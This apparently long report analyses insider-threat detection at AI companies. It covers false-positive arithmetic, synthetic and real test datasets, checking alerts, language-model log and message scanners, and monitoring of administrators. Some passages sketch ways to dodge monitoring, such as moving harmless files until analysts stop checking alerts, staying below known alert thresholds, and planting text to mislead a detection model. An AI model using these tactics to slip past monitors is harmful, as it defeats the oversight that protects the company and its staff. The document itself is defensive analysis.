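The company gets 45 true alerts and about 1,250 false ones. In the table, the detection rate stays at 90 percent and only the false-positive rate changes.

| False-positive rate | True alerts a year | False alerts a year | Precision | Alerts per working day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | 12,500 | 0.4% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 45 | 1,250 | 3.5% | 5 |
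| 0.01% | 45 | 125 | 26% | 0.7 |
| 0.001% | 45 | 12 or 13 | 78% | 0.2 |

A better detection rate would raise precision only slightly. If the software caught all 50 malicious days at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, precision would rise to just 3.8 percent. Halving the false-positive rate instead would nearly double precision.

If false alerts fell at random, about 22 percent of employees would get at least one a year at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, and 92 percent would at a rate of 1 percent. False alerts probably cluster on people with irregular work, such as researchers who move huge files when a training run ends. Fewer people would then come under suspicion, but some would come under suspicion repeatedly.

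The absence of an alert only slightly raises the probability that a day was innocent, from 99.996 percent without monitoring to 99.9996 percent.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), by the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson, applies this arithmetic to software that detects break-ins. His example is a site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day, and two break-ins a day that each leave ten records. Even if the software caught every break-in, it would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2 percent of its alarms would be real.

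Axelsson then looked at published tests and found several systems with false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. These included all of the anomaly detectors, which look for unusual behavior instead of known attacks. The systems are long out of date, so their measured rates are weak evidence about current products, but the arithmetic still applies.

Axelsson also doubted that people would keep responding to alarms if half of them were false. He found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most would no longer trust an alarm with that error rate. Attackers can take advantage of this. Axelsson mentions old security lore that the best time to get past an alarm is during normal working hours, when guards are used to false ones. An engineer at an AI company could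 similarly move large, harmless files every week until the analysts stop checking the alerts.

All of these figures depend on what counts as one event, which Axelsson considered an unsolved problem. Suppose the 50 malicious days belong to five thieves who each need ten days. The company has to detect each thief only once. If the days were independent, even a detection rate of 20 percent per day would give each thief an 89 percent chance of triggering at least one alert. The company could therefore set a much higher alert threshold, miss most malicious days and still catch most thieves, with far fewer false alerts. But the days are not fully independent, since a method that hides the theft one day will probably hide it the next. The first alert may also come as late as the tenth day, after the thief has taken most of the data.

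### The CERT datasets

To measure a detection rate, researchers need records of known insiders, which companies have good reasons not to share. Many researchers therefore use synthetic data from CERT, a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Glasser and Lindauer describe in *Bridging the Gap* how they produced such data for DARPA, the US military's research agency.

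Glasser and Lindauer's software simulates the workstation logs of a large organization over 500 days. It first creates a network of relationships from the organization chart, support roles and friendships, then assigns computers, files and printers to people. Each simulated employee has interests, personality traits and a level of job satisfaction that changes over time. These influence when employees log on, what they read and whom they email. The software then adds a few insiders who follow scenarios that Glasser and Lindauer developed with counterintelligence experts.

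In one scenario, a company lays off part of a team, and an angry employee who kept their job uploads company documents to Dropbox. The logs show the laid-off colleagues disappearing from the staff directory, the remaining employee keeping less regular hours, and then the uploads.

Detecting a simulated insider shows only that a detector can find the pattern the data's designers put in. Glasser and Lindauer explain that their data can confirm, for example, that software correctly picks out the 0.1 percent of staff who use USB drives most. It can't show whether those people are more likely to be thieves, because in the simulation that depends on what the designers assumed. Researchers in the DARPA program who tried to use the data to discover signs of malice did not get useful results.

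High scores on the CERT data may not carry over to a real company, partly because the simulated staff are too regular. Glasser and Lindauer warn that synthetic data is realistic only in the ways its makers designed and tested for. In early versions of the CERT data, emails and web pages were collections of words drawn from Wikipedia articles. Real employees get sick, change teams, rush to meet deadlines and try new tools, and a simulation that leaves most of this out gives a detector fewer chances to raise a false alarm. Axelsson suspected a similar problem in a DARPA test of intrusion detectors. When the testers introduced new attacks, detection rates fell sharply, but false alarms didn't rise. He thought this might be because the innocent traffic had stayed much the same.

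Each dataset also contains very few insiders. A detector that catches five out of five could still have a true detection rate much lower than 100 percent, since a detector with a rate of 55 percent would catch all five about one time in twenty.

Another problem is leakage, where information about the test gets into the training data. Suppose an insider steals files on ten days, and a researcher randomly splits those days between the training and test sets. The detector can learn to recognize that employee or scenario, which would not help it catch a different thief. A fairer split would keep all of one insider's days, and ideally all examples of one scenario, in the same set. Kausar and colleagues grouped similar emails for this reason when choosing the phishing classifier for their system. A classifier they trained on emails from the energy company Enron failed to transfer to an invented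 set of emails about running buildings until they trained it further on emails of that type.

Published scores are also hard to compare because researchers count different things. If software flags one of a thief's ten malicious days, its detection rate is 10 percent by day and 100 percent by person. Some papers report accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, but software that never raised an alert would be 99.996 percent accurate at the company in our example. Others report F1, which combines precision and the detection rate:

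F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

A perfect detector scores 1. The one in our example, which catches 90 percent of malicious days, scores only 0.07.

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) reports that existing methods averaged an F1 of 0.99 on CERT data but 0.83 on ChimeraLog, a newer synthetic dataset with 15 kinds of insider attack. It also reports that the best result it knows of on one release of the CERT data is 0.89. The 0.99 average and the 0.89 best result are consistent only if the tests differed, for example in the release used or in whether they counted people or days. Kausar and colleagues tested their system on 252 simulated users from another release and say their scores are not directly comparable with the 0.89 result.

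### Tests on a real company's records

DARPA later funded a much better test through its Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS) program. A company that the researchers could not name provided real records of about 5,500 people. Monitoring software on their workstations had recorded about 1,000 actions per person per day, including logins, file use, emails, instant messages, printing and web browsing. Senator, Goldberg and colleagues published results for September and October 2012 from a detection system called PRODIGAL in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*.

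A separate red team, led by CERT, simulated the insiders. It wrote scenarios based on documented cases, chose real employees whose normal work fit them, and added invented actions to those employees' records. Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues describe in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data* how fictional narratives were used to specify what to add. In the main scenario, three colleagues conspire by chat and email to steal intellectual property and start their own company, a realistic worry for an AI developer. The researchers looking for the insiders didn't know who they were until after submitting their results.

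There were 13 of these insiders in September, active on 98 user-days (one user's activity on one day), and 6 in October, active on 44. Senator and colleagues ran 484 experiments with detectors that looked for specific suspicious activities, for anything unusual, or for a complete scenario.

The headline result was an AUC (the chance that a random malicious day ranks above a random innocent one) of 0.979. But a high AUC can still leave an analyst with a very poor list. September had roughly 120,000 user-days, going by the paper's base rate of 0.08 percent. With an AUC of 0.97, the average malicious day would rank below 3 percent of the innocent ones, or about 3,600 days. The September results for two detectors show how much this matters:

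| Detector | AUC | Malicious days in top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General anomaly detector | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Detector for a group theft with a leader | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

The general detector had the higher AUC and found more of the 98 malicious days in its top 5,000. But an analyst with time to check only 500 days would have done far better with the other detector, which found 43 malicious days in its top 500, while the general detector found 3. The other detector's AUC was low partly because it ignored 33 malicious days that didn't fit its assumptions. In *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, a later paper from the same project, Goldberg, Young and colleagues acknowledge that AUC may not suit a task where a few insiders have to appear near the top of the ranking.

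Analysts watching a few obvious signs would find it hard to match these results. When Senator and colleagues removed 29 features that looked weak on their own, the general detector's AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.793. The results also depended on what the red team inserted. A detector that looked at web activity did badly because the scenarios involved little of it, so it might still catch someone who uploads files to a website.

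It is easier to detect a conspiracy than to detect every day on which it was active. In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues looked at the two groups of conspirators in October, when the added actions made up only about 0.5 to 0.6 percent of what the conspirators did. An analyst reading down the best detector's ranking of about 150,000 user-days would still have reached one group at position 13 and the other at position 17. The analyst might then have found the rest of each group through their messages. The result is impressive, but the researchers could only tell which detector was best after they had the answers.

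Young and colleagues combined several detectors without using information about which cases were planted. Over eight months, a red team inserted 27 cases based on 13 scenarios, and the best single detector kept changing. The combination's AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 and was always at least 90 percent of the best detector's. In the four months where the researchers could make the comparison, it also did better than detectors designed for the particular scenarios. So a company that doesn't know how its next insider will steal probably loses fairly little by combining general methods.

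Goldberg and colleagues extended the tests to 16 months and 54 cases, with similar results. They note that they couldn't calculate a true precision, detection rate or false-positive rate for the live data, because nobody knew whether any of the 5,500 employees were stealing. Each inserted case also had to fit within one calendar month. CERT had found that two thirds of known cases take less than a month, but the limit excludes the slow thefts that a moving baseline is worst at catching.

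In 2013, Senator and colleagues described PRODIGAL as not yet ready for deployment, but by 2017 Goldberg and colleagues were handing it over to operational users.

Several newer studies returned to synthetic data. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025) used a language model to write log messages, 1 percent of which contained signs of an insider threat. Flynt simulated a company for 51 days with three insiders, who accounted for 106 of 2,904 records. The published tests of Google's Facade also included simulated attacks.

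Test designers have good reason to plant more insiders than a company would really have. At the base rate in our example, a month of PRODIGAL data would contain about five malicious user-days, too few to learn much from. But planting extra insiders makes precision look far better than it would be in use. The table shows the precision that the detector from the start of this section, with its 90 percent detection rate and 0.1 percent false-positive rate, would have at each study's base rate. The comparison is rough because the studies count different things.

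| Setting | Malicious share | Precision of the same detector |
|---|---|---|
| The example company | 0.004% of person-days | 3.5% |
| Senator and colleagues | 0.08% of user-days | 42% |
| Gelman and colleagues | 1% of log messages | 90% |
| Flynt | 3.7% of records | 97% |

The same correction applies to PRODIGAL's results. Nine malicious days in the top 50 is a precision of 18 percent, but the same detection and false-positive rates at the example company would give a precision of about 1 percent. A company buying monitoring software should therefore ask for the false-positive rate and use its own estimate of the base rate to calculate the precision it can expect.

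### Checking an alert

With precision this low, the company has to check alerts before it treats anyone as a suspect. Responding to every alert is expensive when few are real, but ignoring them all makes the software useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* examines the same dilemma with outside hackers and proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise.

One option is to compare each alert with a second source. Suppose the software flags the engineer who downloaded 500 MB on a Thursday. An analyst could look at the endpoint agent's records to find out whether the files went anywhere afterwards. Say that this kind of check passes 90 percent of true alerts and 5 percent of false ones:

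| Stage | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 45 | 1,250 | 3.5% |
| After one check | 40 or 41 | 62 or 63 | 39% |
| After another equally good check | 36 | 3 | 92% |

Each check multiplies the odds of guilt by 90 / 5 = 18. The odds start at 45 to 1,250, or 0.036, and rise to 0.65 after one check and 11.7 after two. But the detection rate falls from 90 percent to 81 percent after the first check and 73 percent after the second.

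These gains require the second source to be independent of the first. If the engineer was fetching code for a product launch, the repository log and the endpoint agent will both show a large download, and the second record adds nothing. If half of the false alerts passed the check for reasons like this, precision would rise only to about 6 percent. A different kind of evidence is better, such as whether the files left the company, whether the work matches an assigned task, or whether badge records show that she was in the building.

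Kausar and colleagues tested a system that required several kinds of evidence before confirming an alert, using ten simulated runs with eight malicious insiders each. Their basic system wrongly confirmed an average of 33.7 alerts per run, compared with 0.2 for the version that required more evidence. The stricter version took longer to confirm real cases, which could matter a lot if someone is copying model weights.

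A rule that requires two signals also misses people who leave only one kind of trace. Flynt's simulated company includes a careless employee who puts a password in a code change and does nothing else suspicious. The rule would never flag him, so Flynt argues for different thresholds for different threats. An exposed password needs an immediate response, and the company can replace it without accusing anyone.

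The first analyst to look at an alert usually doesn't need to know which employee it concerns. The system can replace names with codes until someone approves opening a case, which keeps the analyst from going easy on a friend or being harder on someone with a foreign name. The PRODIGAL researchers worked with coded identities throughout and still found many of the planted insiders. However, an analyst can still identify some people from other details, such as being the only speech researcher in the London office.

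Hiding employees' identities also makes it harder for analysts to recognize an innocent explanation. Senator and colleagues point out that distinguishing thieves from innocent staff often requires personnel records, project assignments and working hours. An analyst could partly solve this by asking the system a narrow question, such as whether the person's project launched that week, instead of opening the whole personnel file.

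Written thresholds for opening a case make it harder to treat similar people differently. A company might require either that two independent sources agree or that restricted files went to an unapproved destination, and in both cases that someone outside the analyst's team approves. It should write the rule before looking at a particular person, because almost anyone's logs contain something odd if an investigator searches for long enough. The threshold should also be higher for actions that could hurt the employee. A weak alert can justify keeping an extra copy of the logs, which does not harm the employee, but suspending an account needs much better evidence.

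The company should also let the employee explain before it decides anything. In our example, 103 alerts remain after one check, and about 60 percent of them are still false, so if the company disciplined everyone whose alert remained, most of the people it punished would be innocent. An engineer can often explain an alert in five minutes by pointing to a task, a manager's request or a coding agent that opened the files for her. Someone has to check the explanation against other records, because a thief will have one too.

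Asking an employee to explain an alert can warn a thief. The company can reduce this risk by first saving the logs and a copy of the laptop's disk, and perhaps by temporarily limiting large transfers. It shouldn't use the risk as an excuse to put off the conversation for months, since an innocent employee can easily forget why she opened a file last spring.

### How insiders first come to notice

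Software is only one way to detect insider threats. Colleagues report concerns, auditors find discrepancies, and outsiders sometimes find leaked data before the company knows about the leak.

Counts of discovered cases leave out thieves who were never found, so they can't show which detection method works best. If colleagues' tips led to half of the cases a company found, tips might have a high detection rate, or the company might have left most of its alerts unreviewed, as the FDIC did. When a colleague reports an engineer and the logs then prove the theft, the wording of a survey question can also affect whether the case is attributed to the tip, the logs or the investigator. Companies that sell monitoring also pay for surveys about insiders, so it is worth checking who funded a figure.

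The tests described earlier have the same gap, because the red team modeled its scenarios on documented cases. Good results on these tests show only that a detector can find people who resemble insiders who have already been caught.

Colleagues had noticed something in almost 40 percent of cases in the Defense Department study that RAND cites. That figure may be too high, since an arrest changes how people remember a colleague. People who notice something also may not report it.

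A tip can still be very useful as a second source. If colleagues independently reported concerns about 40 percent of thieves and 1 percent of innocent staff (the second figure is invented), a report would multiply the odds that someone is a thief by 40. This would raise the precision of the original alerts from 3.5 percent to 59 percent for the people reported. If colleagues were five times as likely to report innocent people of one nationality, a report about someone in that group would multiply the odds by only 8, and precision would reach 22 percent. A tip also stops being independent once the person making it has heard that security is asking questions.

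## Language models that read staff messages and activity

Checking alerts requires reading many emails and log entries. Language models read much faster than analysts, so companies and researchers have used them to trace leaks, assess activity logs, and scan messages for malicious intent or discontent. Unlike leak tracing, which starts from a known leak, log analysis and message scanning usually start with no known wrongdoing, so even a small error rate can put many innocent people under suspicion.

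### Tracing a known leak

In February 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI uses a special version of ChatGPT to find employees who leak internal information. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which summarizes the report, the account came from one person familiar with the matter. The tool can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The process has three steps:

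1. After a news article about the company's internal affairs comes out, the security team gives the text to the tool.
2. The tool looks for files and channels that contain the published information.
3. It shows who had access to them and suggests possible sources of the leak.

Ben's Bites' *Source*, a news aggregator's listing of the original story, adds that the tool compares articles with access logs. ITC.ua's *OpenAI запустила кастомний ChatGPT, який слідкує за листуванням працівників*, a second-hand Ukrainian account, reports that it can also match information a journalist has reworded. That would be an advantage over document fingerprints, which match shared phrases. OpenAI hasn't published the design. The Decoder suggests it may be related to an internal data-analysis agent the company's engineers have described, which also draws on Slack and Google Docs.

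It is unclear whether the tool has ever caught anyone, and ITC.ua found no public confirmation that OpenAI had dismissed anyone because of it. Ámbito's *OpenAI usó inteligencia artificial para identificar a un empleado* reports that OpenAI said its models helped identify the employee accused of hiding a recorder, but didn't explain how. An adviser quoted in Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee* thinks people did the main work.

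A tool that finds the right document may still leave many possible leakers. Suppose an article quotes a sentence from a planning document that 400 employees have permission to open. The sentence appears in only one version, which 30 of them opened before the article came out. If one of the 30 is the leaker and nothing else distinguishes them, the probability for each is 1/30, or about 3 percent, compared with 0.25 percent based on permissions alone. But the leaker may instead have heard a colleague read the sentence out in a meeting. If there is a 40 percent chance of that, the probability for each of the 30 falls to 0.6 / 30, or 2 percent.

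A second leak can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Say the same reporter later quotes another document, which 40 of the 400 employees opened, and three people are on both lists. If one person leaked both documents after opening them herself, each of the three has a one in three chance of being the leaker. But two random lists of 30 and 40 people out of 400 would share 30 × 40 / 400 = 3 names on average, so if the reporter had two sources, the overlap isn't evidence against anyone on both lists. The overlap would be even larger among colleagues on the same project, because they open the same files. The lists can't justify accusing anyone, but they can help a security team decide which records to look at next.

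The search also works the same way whether the article revealed an unreleased product or a safety problem that an employee may have had a legal right to report. ITC.ua points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently announced stronger protections for whistleblowers. A company could have a lawyer review each article before the security team searches for its source.

### Judging activity logs

The simplest way to use a language model on logs is to paste entries into a prompt and ask which ones look like insider threats. Gelman and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, both now old models. They gave each model 385 synthetic messages, four of them malicious, in batches of 32, and ran the test three times. Both models caught all four malicious messages every time, but Claude also flagged 35 to 42 innocent messages per run, and GPT-4o flagged 165 to 174. In a test with 385 messages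 and no threats, Claude flagged 45 and GPT-4o flagged 177.

The paper also reports AUCs of 0.994 and 0.960, which look far too high for models that raised so many false alarms. This is probably because its formula for scoring each message uses the correct answer, so these AUCs are not good evidence of how well the models rank messages.

The choice of model can greatly affect how many innocent entries a system flags. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and reports tests of six models with the same prompt on CERT data. On one release of the data, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B both caught about 99 percent of malicious entries, but DeepSeek-V3 flagged 2.2 percent of innocent ones and Llama flagged 64.4 percent. Results also varied with the data, as a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, flagged 16.3 percent of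 innocent entries on that release and 1.9 percent on another.

RedChronos tries to deal with this by having several models vote. Each model gets a weight out of 100, calculated from its precision, detection rate, accuracy and false-positive rate, and models that score 80 or less are excluded. If all four measures count equally, DeepSeek-V3 gets a weight of 97 on the first release and Llama gets 55, so Llama is excluded. The system also shows a language model examples of right and wrong answers, has it rewrite the prompt, keeps the best new version and repeats the process.

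It isn't clear that the voting helped, because RedChronos's published scores on each release are identical to those of the best single model. The voting weights come from the models' performance on the test set, and Li and colleagues improved the prompts using 4,000 entries from one of the releases they tested on. A company that chose models and prompts before seeing the answers would probably do worse.

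RedChronos reduced the number of log samples Xiaohongshu's staff had to analyze by about 90 percent, based on historical data, but the company gives no figure for how many real insiders it caught or missed. The internal logs came mostly from email systems, network gateways and security software, so much of the saved work may have involved outdated laptops and suspicious programs. RedChronos can also cut off an employee's access to the internal network before passing a serious case to a person. With a false-positive rate of 2.2 percent and malicious activity as rare as in the earlier example company, only about 0.2 percent of alerts would be real, so automatic suspensions would mostly affect innocent people.

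The way a company presents logs to the model also affects the model's results. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) warns that examples of suspicious entries in a prompt may affect how the model judges unrelated entries. In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026) got better results from structured records than from the same events written out as text.

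One approach splits the work between two models. It puts each person's logs in time order and cuts them into overlapping windows of ten events. The first model reads a window, usually along with the three most similar windows from that person's recent past, and gives it 17 scores between 0 and 1 for signs such as use of memory sticks, activity outside working hours, and actions that don't fit the person's job. The second model receives only the scores for 20 windows in a row and marks each window as malicious or innocent, so it can pick up a pattern that builds over time.

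The best version had an F1 of 64 percent, compared with 53 percent for an earlier method that was tested differently. But 46 percent of the windows were malicious, so a program that marked every window as malicious would have scored 63 percent. Six of the eight versions scored lower. The best one caught 94 percent of malicious windows, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 86 percent of innocent ones. Alghamdi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.146 between its answers and the truth, where guessing gets 0 and a perfect detector gets 1. That is better than guessing but far too weak for a company to use.

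### Catching the thief and blaming the victim

Flynt separates deciding whom to investigate from deciding who is guilty. In the triage stage, a model reviews records seven days at a time and flags anyone with at least two suspicious signals. In the verdict stage, it reads all of each flagged person's records, including Slack messages, and classifies the person as innocent, suspicious or a likely threat. When Flynt ran ten models on the same simulated company, all ten found the two guilty employees used for scoring, one disgruntled and one malicious.

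| Models | Share of innocent staff flagged in records without threats | Innocent people passed on by triage | Innocent people in the final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral 2, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, Mistral Large, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-Coder | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6% | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 39 | 1 |

Llama 3.3 70B's final verdict was as good as those of seven other models, but it investigated nearly everyone to reach it. It also raised the most false alarms of any model in RedChronos's test, which suggests that it readily flags activity as suspicious.

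The innocent person in the final verdicts was Chris, a simulated employee whose account the malicious insider had taken over. The insider phoned Chris, and 17 minutes later somebody signed in to his account from a Mac on a home internet connection, using a typed one-time code. Chris normally used an iPhone or Android phone and approved sign-ins in other ways. He was also working as usual in other programs that day. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that the session didn't match his devices or habits and concluded that somebody else was using his account.

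The other eight models linked the phone call to the sign-in but still rated Chris suspicious or a likely threat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted that all his other sign-ins that day were normal. DeepSeek v3.2 described him as a victim of social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) but also rated him suspicious. The models could choose only among the three verdicts, and a fourth for stolen accounts might have prevented some of these errors.

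This is weak evidence for ranking the models, because the difference between the top two and the next six depends entirely on one fictional person. It is better evidence that the mistake is common, since models from several companies made it in the same way. At an AI developer, the same mistake would make an employee a suspect in a theft committed by a spy who had stolen her password.

### What the simulations leave out

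Synthetic logs are useful for comparing models because every model gets the same records and the researchers know the correct answers. They can also make a bad design easy to spot. A model that flags most employees at a small simulated company should not be used at a real one.

But the simulated logs often include clues that real logs wouldn't. In Flynt's data, the record of the sign-in to Chris's account has a field that links it to the earlier phone call and gives the gap in minutes. Another field links the last step of a file theft to the day it began. An investigator at a real company would have to work out these connections, so the perfect detection of both guilty employees is less impressive than it looks.

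Every window in the test by Alghamdi and colleagues comes from one of 99 insiders. Even the innocent windows come from just before or after a period of malicious activity. The test can therefore measure whether the models can identify when an insider was stealing, but not how often they would flag somebody who never stole anything. The researchers also told the second model in its prompt that malicious windows come in bursts, which is how they picked those windows.

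These false-positive rates are therefore unreliable predictors of how many real employees a system would flag. A company could get a much better estimate, though still not a measure of the detection rate, by running a model on a month of its own past logs, without acting on the alerts, and having analysts check a random sample of the people the model flagged.

### Reading messages for intent or discontent

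Older methods of scanning messages count words. The simplest ones use lists of words, such as those expressing anger or threats, and flag people who use them unusually often. Psycholinguistic methods, which *Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection through Data Synthesis and Analysis* (2025) cites as earlier work, try to infer a writer's state of mind from their word choice.

Trained classifiers give each word a weight instead. Kausar and colleagues use a common formula that gives more weight to rare words:

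word score = count in the message × ln(number of messages / messages containing the word)

If "invoice" appears in 100 of 10,000 emails, each use scores ln(100) = 4.6, while a word that appears in every email scores 0. The classifier multiplies each of up to 10,000 word scores by a weight it learned from examples, then adds the results. The examples were spam and ordinary mail from Enron, so it learned to recognize spam rather than what an employee planning a theft would write. This probably helps explain why it failed on emails about operating buildings.

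Word counts also miss the context. "I could kill whoever wrote this script" is an ordinary complaint between programmers. Safety researchers at an AI developer write about stolen weights and deception as part of their job, so a word list would keep flagging them. "Can you leave the blue folder where we said?" contains no suspicious words but might be part of a theft.

A language model can read the whole conversation and consider who is writing. It can distinguish a researcher describing an experiment from someone proposing to take files, at least when the text makes the difference clear. It can also recognize the same idea in different words or another language. But it only has the text, so it may misread daily insults between two friends as a sign that they are about to quit.

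According to Li and colleagues, *Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection* used language models to look for insider-threat sentiment in job reviews and compared the models' judgments with those of human experts. Agreement with experts shows that a model identifies anger much as people do, but not that people who write angry reviews are more likely to steal.

In Flynt's simulation, software adds passive-aggressive remarks to the disgruntled employee's Slack messages and removes the emotion from the malicious insider's, because a careful thief would hide resentment. Eight of the ten models noticed both changes. The other two, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder, missed the malicious insider's flat tone. None of the ten wrongly cited a change in tone as evidence against an innocent person.

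That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the verdict stage reads messages only from people who passed triage. For most of the models, only one innocent person got that far. The test hardly covers a real workplace, where hundreds of people complain and nearly all of them are honest. And if both angrier and calmer messages count as signs of a threat, almost any change of mood counts as one.

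Flynt also gives no separate error rates for sarcasm, for people writing in a second language, or for legitimate criticism. Evidence on all three seems very thin, but the errors are easy to imagine. A model that takes "great, another weekend launch" literally will record the employee as happy. An engineer whose English is good but blunt may seem hostile, especially to a model trained mostly on American office email.

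Measures of writing style could further disadvantage second-language writers. The email analysis by Kausar and colleagues compares a message with the sender's usual style and estimates the probability that AI wrote it. An engineer who starts using a chatbot to correct her English could score high for both unusual style and AI authorship, even if her work hasn't changed. Writing style can also reveal personal details that an employer has tried to hide from the analyst. Kausar and colleagues cite earlier research that identified writers' gender with 80 percent accuracy, although they do no such profiling themselves.

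Dissent may be the hardest of these to deal with, because a scan can correctly detect what somebody feels but misjudge what it means. Suppose 500 of 5,000 employees write something angry about management in a year, and three of them also steal data. A scan that detected anger perfectly would be wrong about 99.4 percent of the people it flagged as possible thieves. Some of the critics may also be trying to help. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* relays that some OpenAI staff who warned about weak security came to think that management cared more about competing with Google and Anthropic than about protecting the technology. A message saying so would look like discontent, even though these employees wanted the company to be harder to steal from.

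Inferring intent is harder still. The system by Kausar and colleagues estimates what each person is trying to do, but it gets these estimates from simulated employees whose goals and plans are part of the program, information a real company doesn't have. Even in the simulation, the version with such signals had a higher F1 than the basic system (0.77 compared with 0.57) but wrongly confirmed almost 50% more alerts, an average of 49.3 per run.

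### Evidence, explanations and access

Language models sometimes make things up, which is dangerous when an analyst reads a summary instead of the records. A model might report that an engineer copied run_41.yaml to a memory stick when she only opened it. To prevent this, the company can require a record number for every claim and use ordinary software to check the person, file and time against that record. The software can check quotations from messages in the same way. This would catch an invented event, but it would not have helped Chris, because the evidence against him was real and the models misinterpreted it.

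Flynt found a milder form of invention when he replaced the structured instructions with conversational ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 made up 23 names for suspicious behaviors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made up 17. The names were mostly accurate descriptions, and the verdict scores didn't change, but software that looks for fixed labels can't use invented names. In one case, Opus correctly called Chris the victim of a phone scam, but the scoring program counted the answer as a miss.

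An insider can also plant text meant to mislead the model, which is one reason RedChronos checks incoming logs for attacks on the model.

Explanations can seem more reliable than they are, even when they come from inside the model. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, examined detectors trained to predict text that describes innocent employees' days. A day gets a high score if the model's predictions, averaged over all the tokens in its text, are poor. But some of that text describes the employee's position and simulated personality, so an employee can get a high score because those are unusual.

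For example, suppose each day's text has 20 tokens about the person and 80 about what she did. For a researcher with a rare job, the model's average error is 2.0 on the first part and 0.5 on the second, so her score is (20 × 2.0 + 80 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.8. For a colleague with a common job, the errors are 0.5 and 0.8, so her score is 0.74. The researcher ranks higher although her colleague's behavior was more unusual. On CERT data, Angdembay found that counting only the errors about behavior raised the chance that an insider's malicious day would outrank one of her own normal days from 68 to 85 percent.

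Researchers can try to explain such a score by finding patterns of activity inside the model, called features, that are stronger on malicious days. In one of Angdembay's analyses, the five chosen features were active on only 14 of the 73 malicious days set aside for checking, and all 14 came from two people. In another, removing the chosen features worsened the model's predictions, but no more on malicious days than on normal ones, so the features were not specific to theft.

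To measure how much a feature matters, a researcher compares removing it with making a similar change that leaves it in place, and must decide what counts as similar. Angdembay searched for small adjustments to that choice that would make the feature's measured effect disappear. In 33 of 34 runs, an adjustment of at most 18 percent of the distance between two standard choices removed at least 58 percent of the effect. Random adjustments of the same size usually changed the effect very little, so an ordinary check would have made the explanation look reliable. An analyst who sees a feature named something like "data theft" next to an employee's score should treat the name as a guess.

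All of these uses require a system that can search a lot of private material at once. Palazzolo, in *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*, cites former employees who said that everyone at the 3,000-person company constantly uses Slack to discuss work. Those messages probably include complaints about managers, health problems and job offers as well as trade secrets. Searching them used to require someone with access, time and a good idea of where to look, but with a language model, one person can ask who has been talking about leaving and get an answer in a minute.

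Such a system is also a good target for a thief. According to UA.News, court filings allege that an OpenAI engineer used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' trips to Saudi Arabia. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* also reports alleged searches for executives' calendars and meeting locations. That tool was for ordinary staff, and a leak tracer that can also read everyone's email would reveal far more to anyone who got into it. A company can limit the damage by keeping the tracer switched off until there is a leak to investigate, then letting it search only the documents and channels connected with that leak.

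## Monitoring administrators, security staff and executives

All of the controls described so far depend on people who have the power to operate or change them. Even if a company keeps a leak tracer switched off until it has a leak to investigate, somebody has to be able to switch it on. An administrator can raise the cap on outbound data and may be able to delete the record of doing so. A security analyst knows how large a download has to be to trigger an alert and can stay just below that size. A chief executive may have no unusual access but can tell somebody to make an exception.

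Administrators and security engineers are privileged users, meaning they can change systems, permissions or logs. They are usually a small share of the staff. In May 2025, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security and related roles. Companies need different methods to monitor administrators, security staff and executives, because an administrator can alter the monitoring records, a security analyst can misuse them, and an executive can overrule the people who read them.

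### Administrators

A company can require administrators to connect to servers through a gateway that records each session. Suppose an administrator has to correct a setting on a server that holds model weights. He signs in to the gateway with a security key and enters the number of the repair task. The gateway opens the connection with a password that he never sees, saves every command and the server's response, and closes the connection after an hour. A colleague can later replay the session and compare it with the task.

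In February 2026, Anthropic reported a similar time limit that required employees with privileged cloud accounts to sign in again every hour. The limit was meant to restrict what a thief could do with stolen credentials, so it wouldn't stop misuse by the account's real owner.

Recording a few people is much cheaper than recording everyone. A year of screen images for 100 administrators would take about 21 TB, a fiftieth of the total for all 5,000 staff. But recordings can be hard to interpret. If an administrator runs a prepared script called cleanup.sh, the recording shows one harmless-looking command, so the gateway also has to save a copy of the script. The administrator may also be able to avoid the gateway by using an emergency account, which companies need in case the gateway breaks. Companies can split the account's password between two people and alert another team whenever anyone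 uses the account.

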